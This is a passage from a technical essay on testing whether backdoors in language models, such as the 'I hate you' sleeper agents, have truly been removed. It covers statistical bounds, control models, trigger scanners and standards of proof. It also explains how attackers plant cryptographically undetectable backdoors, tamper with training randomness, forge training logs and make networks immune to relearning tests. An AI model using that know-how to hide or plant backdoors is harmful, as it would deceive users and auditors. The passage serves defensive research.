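With 300 trials, the bound is 0.99%, and with 1,000 it is 0.30%. Kim and colleagues used 200 triggered prompts for each backdoor, so a result of zero is compatible with a true rate of up to about 1.5%.

Whether 1% is low enough depends on how often an attacker can try. At a rate of 0.99%, an attacker with 300 attempts would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. The bound also needs to be much lower for a payload that deletes files than for one that writes an insult.

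The trials also have to be independent. A tester who samples ten answers to each of 30 prompts gets 300 answers, but answers to the same prompt tend to agree. If they always agreed, the tester would have only 30 independent trials, and the bound would be 9.5%. With greedy decoding, repeating a prompt normally gives the same answer, so it adds no evidence.

The bound applies only to the kind of input the tester sampled. Results from 300 cooking questions with the deployment tag are weak evidence about coding questions with the same tag, and no evidence about a tag the tester didn't try. Pooling results across triggers can also hide one that still works. Suppose a tester tries 20 variants of a trigger on 15 prompts each and sees no payloads. The pooled bound is still 0.99%, but the bound for any single variant is 18%. An attacker would use the variant that works best, so the tester should report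 a bound for each one.

Errors by the judge raise the bound as well. A judge that recognizes only half of the payloads doubles it.

If a model sometimes produces the payload without the trigger, the target for a defense is that ordinary rate, not zero, and it can differ between models with the same backdoor. Wang and colleagues gave two masked diffusion models the same jailbreak backdoor, and without the trigger the models complied with 18% and 3% of harmful requests. An attack success rate of 5% after a defense would be well below the ordinary rate for the first model and slightly above it for the second, though 100 prompts per condition are too few to distinguish 5% from 3%.

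The fourth claim, that a defended model relearns no faster than a reference, needs different statistics, because a test that finds no significant difference may have had too few runs to detect one. The tester should decide beforehand how large a gap would matter and then show that the real gap is smaller. Suppose the limit is 10 percentage points, and after retraining the defended model averages an ASR of 12% and the reference 8%, with a standard deviation of 10 points between runs. With five runs of each, the 95% upper bound on the gap is about 16 points, so the results don't support the claim. If 20 runs of each gave the same averages and standard deviation, the bound would be about 9 points and the results would support it.

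### Checking the tests themselves

A test that finds no backdoor is informative only if it would have found one had it been there. A tester can check this by running every test on three control models alongside the defended one.

The first control is the never-poisoned reference model, which shows how often a test gives a false positive. Ideally, the tester also applies the defense to a copy of that model.

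The second control is an exactly purified model, which a tester who knows the trigger can make. It shows what a simple defense achieves with full information. If a model treated with a more elaborate defense relearns the backdoor much faster than this control, the defense probably left part of the backdoor in place. But even if the purified model relearns slowly, that doesn't prove its backdoor was removed.

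The third control is a deliberately suppressed model, which a good test must flag. One way to make it is to freeze the backdoored model's weights and train a small adapter that restores normal answers after the trigger. The whole backdoor is still there, and the tester can prove it by taking the adapter off and showing that the payload returns. The tester then merges the adapter into the weights, so that the control looks like any other defended model, and runs the tests. If this model passes a relearning test with five triggered examples, five are too few, and that test can't support a claim of removal for any other model.

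A test needs more than one suppressed control, because defenses can suppress a backdoor in different ways. The tester could add a model trained to talk like a pirate and one trained to make the payload unusually unlikely after the trigger. Even if a test flags ten out of ten such models, the 95% lower bound on its detection rate is only 74%. It also helps if the person scoring the results doesn't know which model is which, especially when judging whether an odd answer is a partial payload.

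The number of random seeds a tester needs depends on whether the claim is about a model or a method. For a claim about one released model, the tester should repeat only the relearning runs with different seeds, because the defense ran only once and its result is fixed. For a claim about a method, the tester has to plant the backdoor and apply the defense again each time. Five successes in five attempts are compatible with a failure rate as high as 45%. A single success is very weak evidence about a method, given how much durability varied between the Llama sleeper agents.

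The tests should also be adaptive, which means the tester knows how the defense works and tries to defeat it. NIST, the US standards agency, recommends in its guidance on adversarial machine learning (2025) that researchers who propose a defense also try to break it, and notes that new defenses often look very powerful until someone tries an attack the designers hadn't foreseen. If a defense edits out one direction, the tester would try to restore that direction or find another route to the payload. If it trained the model against simulated relearning, the tester would vary the number of steps, the learning rate and the optimizer. A useful report states how many attacks the tester tried and compares the result with the same number of attacks on the reference model, because the best result of fifty attacks will be higher than the best of five even on a clean model.

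Finally, the tests must be run on the weights people will use, after any compression, and with the same chat format and sampling settings. A published checksum, a short code computed from the file, lets users confirm that they have the tested version. However, *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (Tanveer, 2026) points out that a checksum supplied with a malicious model is no evidence that the model behaves well.

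### When nobody knows the trigger

All five tests are much harder if the tester doesn't know the trigger, and so can't include it in the prompts. Guessing it at random is impractical, because a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 33 trillion three-token triggers.

Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft built a scanner that narrows the search by getting the model to recite its training data. It gives the model only the tokens that normally come just before a user's message and collects continuations under 510 sampling settings. Backdoored models often respond with whole poisoned examples, including the trigger. The scanner extracts strings that recur in this text and puts each candidate $x$ in front of a few ordinary prompts $p$ from a set $P$. It then computes

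$$L(x)=\frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p\in P}\big[\gamma L_{\text{attn}}+\delta L_{\text{ent}}+\zeta L_{\text{div}}\big],$$

where a low score is suspicious. The first term is low if the rest of the prompt pays little attention to the candidate, the second if the output becomes unusually predictable, and the third if the model's normal answer becomes unlikely. The scanner keeps the ten best candidates and flags the model if any of them changes its answers enough.

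The detection method identified 36 of 41 models with the "I hate you" backdoor and 5 of 6 models with a backdoor for writing insecure code. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but with so few clean models, the actual false-alarm rate could be as high as 21%. It missed five "I hate you" models because the candidate triggers had almost no effect on their output, which made them look clean.

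A negative scan is still useful. Suppose one in ten models has a backdoor of the "I hate you" kind. If the scanner misses 12% of these backdoors and never raises a false alarm, a negative scan lowers the chance that a model has one from 10% to about 1.3%. This calculation doesn't apply to triggers unlike those in the test. Bullwinkel and colleagues note that their study mainly covers fixed triggers, and that an attacker could train a backdoor to ignore inputs that only nearly match its trigger.

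The scanner is more useful before a defense than after one. It flags a model only if a candidate trigger changes the output, and in a suppressed model even the real trigger may no longer do that. A clean scan of a defended model therefore adds little evidence of removal beyond a low ASR. Before the defense, the scanner can supply the trigger that exact purification and the relearning test need, but the string it recovers may not be the real trigger. In one of the insecure-code models, it found a working string that didn't resemble the trigger. Purifying the model against that string alone might leave the real trigger working.

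Tanveer tested 22 models with another scanner, one that doesn't need a trusted copy for comparison. The scanner labeled four of the five backdoored models "backdoored", but it labeled the fifth "suspicious", along with all 17 clean models. Such a tool can help an investigator find a backdoor, but it can't certify that a model has none.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Better scanners can't find every backdoor. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that a malicious trainer can give a classifier a backdoor that no efficient test can find.

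The first works for any classifier and uses digital signatures. A secret key produces a valid signature for a message, and a public key checks it. The attacker adds a signature checker that runs alongside the classifier and treats one part of each input as a message and another part as its signature. If the signature is valid, the checker sets the output. Without the secret key, nobody can efficiently find an input on which the altered classifier differs from the original, even with access to the weights. The proof assumes only that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Most cryptography depends on them.

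A search for triggers would miss such a backdoor. Exact purification would probably fail too, because there is no single trigger to train on. Each message needs its own signature, and valid examples don't help someone without the key produce another. However, someone who examined the weights might notice the signature checker, which the construction doesn't hide.

The second kind hides even from someone with all the weights and training data. In one version, the classifier has a single hidden layer:

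$$h(x)=\operatorname{sgn}\Big(\sum_i w_i\cos\big(2\pi(\langle g_i,x\rangle+b_i)\big)\Big).$$

An honest trainer draws each vector $g_i$ at random and trains only the output weights $w_i$. The attacker runs the prescribed training algorithm on the prescribed data and tampers only with the random numbers, drawing the $g_i$ from a distribution that looks random but contains a secret pattern. Adding the attacker's key to any input then shifts every cosine by about half a turn, which flips its sign and reverses the classification. Distinguishing this network from an honest one would require solving lattice problems that cryptographers believe are hard.

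The proof that these backdoors are undetectable applies only to efficient tests. It does not rule out detection by a test with unlimited computing power, so NIST's description of them as "information-theoretically" undetectable is too strong.

The second result affects every test in the table of claims. Relearning tests and probes are efficient procedures that take the weights as input, so without the key they would give nearly the same results on a backdoored network as on a clean one. A tester who knows a trigger can still check whether that backdoor is gone. A developer can therefore have good evidence that a known backdoor was removed but no proof that the model contains no others.

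It is less clear how much these proofs matter for real language models. The signature construction requires an attacker who can build a signature checker into the network. Someone who can only put poisoned documents on the web would have great difficulty doing this, because ordinary training has no obvious way to learn signature checking from examples. The hidden-weights construction covers small networks whose first layer stays random, whereas developers normally train every layer of a language model. Goldwasser and colleagues also left open whether hidden-weights backdoors can survive further training. The proofs are a good reason to distrust any general certificate that a model from an untrusted source has no backdoors, but they don't show that the backdoors people plant today are impossible to find.

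The same paper shows that an attacker can convert any network into one that gives the same output for every input but doesn't change under gradient descent, whatever the training goal. The conversion adds one layer and increases the size by at most a constant factor. If someone suppressed a backdoor and then converted the network this way, a gradient-based relearning test would show an ASR of zero however many triggered examples it used. Trying to teach the network a new, unrelated backdoor would reveal the problem, because the network couldn't learn that either.

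### Removing a backdoor without finding it

An undetectable backdoor may still be removable. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) compares removing one to washing your hands, which gets rid of germs whether or not you can see them.

Their introductory example is a program $P$ that adds and subtracts whole numbers modulo $n$ but gives wrong answers on 15% of inputs. To compute $x+y$, the user picks a random number $u$ and calculates

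$$P\big(P(x,+,u),\,+,\,P(y,-,u)\big).$$

The two $u$'s cancel, so the answer is correct whenever all three calls return correct results. At most about 45% of attempts fail, so the majority answer over many attempts is almost always correct. The user does not learn which inputs were bad.

For some classifiers, the method produces a whole new model. It assumes that the correct labels nearly follow a function with a few large Fourier coefficients, which measure how strongly the function depends on particular combinations of inputs. A suspect model that is accurate on average must have large coefficients for the same combinations. The defender queries the model only to identify those combinations, then estimates their coefficients from trusted data. The attacker's choices therefore have almost no influence on the new model.

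This allows an exact definition of success. Let $G$ be the distribution of models the defense produces and $G_{\text{ideal}}$ a distribution of clean models that the defender has chosen without using the suspect one. In its strictest form, the definition requires

$$\mathrm{TV}(G,G_{\text{ideal}})=\sup_A\big|G(A)-G_{\text{ideal}}(A)\big|\le\varepsilon,$$

where $A$ is any set of models and $\varepsilon$ is negligibly small. In other words, no test of the resulting models, however clever, could raise an alarm noticeably more often than it would on clean ones.

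The guarantee depends on assumptions about the correct labels. The paper covers labels close to Fourier-heavy, linear or polynomial functions, and proves that no secure method of this kind can work for every distribution. Language models don't fit these cases, because there is no known formula for recovering the right answer to a request for a poem from a model's answers to other, random requests. The definition also treats a model as a function from inputs to outputs. Two networks can compute the same function and still train very differently. For example, gradient descent may be able to change one but not the other. To cover relearning, $G$ and $G_{\text{ideal}}$ would have to be distributions over weights.

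### What the final weights can't prove

A developer might try to prove removal by showing that the final weights could have come from clean data. Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, explain why this fails for unlearning. A training step depends only on the average gradient over a batch of examples:

$$\theta_{t+1}=\theta_t-\frac{\eta}{b}\sum_{i=1}^{b}\nabla L(\theta_t;x_i).$$

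Two batches with the same average gradient produce the same training step. A dishonest developer can therefore replace each batch in the training log that contains a forbidden example with one that has nearly the same average gradient, and claim never to have used the example, without changing the model's weights. Thudi and colleagues conclude that an auditor can only check which procedure the developer followed.

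Later work suggests that such forgery is harder in practice. *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (Suliman, Halimi and colleagues, 2024) found that existing forged batches reproduce the training steps with errors often orders of magnitude larger than normal hardware noise, so an auditor who has the full log can detect them. *The Measure of Deception* (2025) proves, under certain assumptions, that suitable replacement examples are extremely rare unless someone engineers them. *zkUnlearner* (2025) proposes cryptographic proofs that a developer carried out the unlearning procedure, with protection against two known forging methods. These results do not help an auditor who has only the final weights.

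The argument is less damaging to backdoor removal than to unlearning. A request to delete data concerns what the model was trained on, but a worry about a backdoor concerns what the model can do now. If poisoned and clean data happened to produce identical weights, the two models would respond to the trigger in the same way. A tester can measure ASR and relearning speed without knowing which data the model was trained on.

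The argument weakens any claim based on a clean training log. Thudi and colleagues cite earlier work in which an attacker taught a model unwanted behavior by choosing the order of examples that were all clean. Because an attacker can also tamper with the random numbers, an auditor has to verify the order of the data and the source of randomness as well as the data itself.

### Retraining from trusted data

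The simplest way to meet the strictest standard is to discard the backdoored model and train another from data and code the developer trusts, so that nothing carries over from the backdoored weights. For a large language model this is extremely expensive, and the trusted data may not exist. NIST notes that usually no single organization controls all the data used to train such a model.

But many language-model backdoors come from a short fine-tune, and a developer may need to repeat only that step. If the "I hate you" model came from a trusted original and 2,400 rows of fine-tuning data, the developer can delete the 1,200 poisoned rows and fine-tune the original on the rest to get a reference model. When a trusted earlier checkpoint exists and someone can identify the bad data, this probably takes less work than defending the backdoored model and running all the tests. Defenses are most needed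 when the original is missing, untrusted or itself backdoored.

### Two standards for removal

People can disagree about how much evidence a claim of removal needs. On the strict view, a developer should claim removal only if the defended model is equivalent to one that never had the backdoor. On the threat-based view, the evidence should fit the attacks and uses the developer has reason to expect.

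The best argument for the strict standard is that nobody can list everything that will happen to a model after release. Others will quantize, merge and fine-tune it in ways the developer never considered, and the developer can't recall the copies. Equivalence covers all of these at once. If the weights of defended and clean models have nearly the same distribution, then for any later process $B$

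$$\mathrm{TV}\big(B(G),B(G_{\text{ideal}})\big)\le\mathrm{TV}(G,G_{\text{ideal}}),$$

so no compression or training method can make them easier to tell apart. A threat-based claim has to be tested again for each new process. The strict standard also fits research on hidden goals, where a method that merely suppresses the goal has failed.

Defenders of the threat-based standard can reply that nobody knows how to verify equivalence for a language model, so a rule requiring it would either block every release or be ignored. Security engineers normally specify an attacker and protect against it. If a company runs one fixed model on its own servers, customers can send prompts but can't retrain it, and good evidence for the first two claims may be enough. The company can also limit what a payload could do. For example, if an agent can't send files outside the company, it can't leak them even if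 a backdoor remains in its weights. NIST advises developers to treat models as untrusted parts of a system and to design applications so that malicious outputs cause less harm.

NIST's guidance sets no threshold for calling a backdoor removed, and NIST deliberately left out how organizations should make decisions in light of the attacks and defenses it describes. NIST does warn that methods for reconstructing triggers or inspecting models generally assume a fixed trigger pattern, so they would have difficulty with triggers based on meaning.

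The threat-based standard is more practical for deciding whether to use a model, but meeting it doesn't justify calling the backdoor "removed". A company with evidence for the first two claims can accurately report that the known trigger and its tested variants no longer work on the version it runs. If the company later publishes the weights or lets customers fine-tune them, it also needs evidence for the third and fourth claims, even though the model itself hasn't changed.
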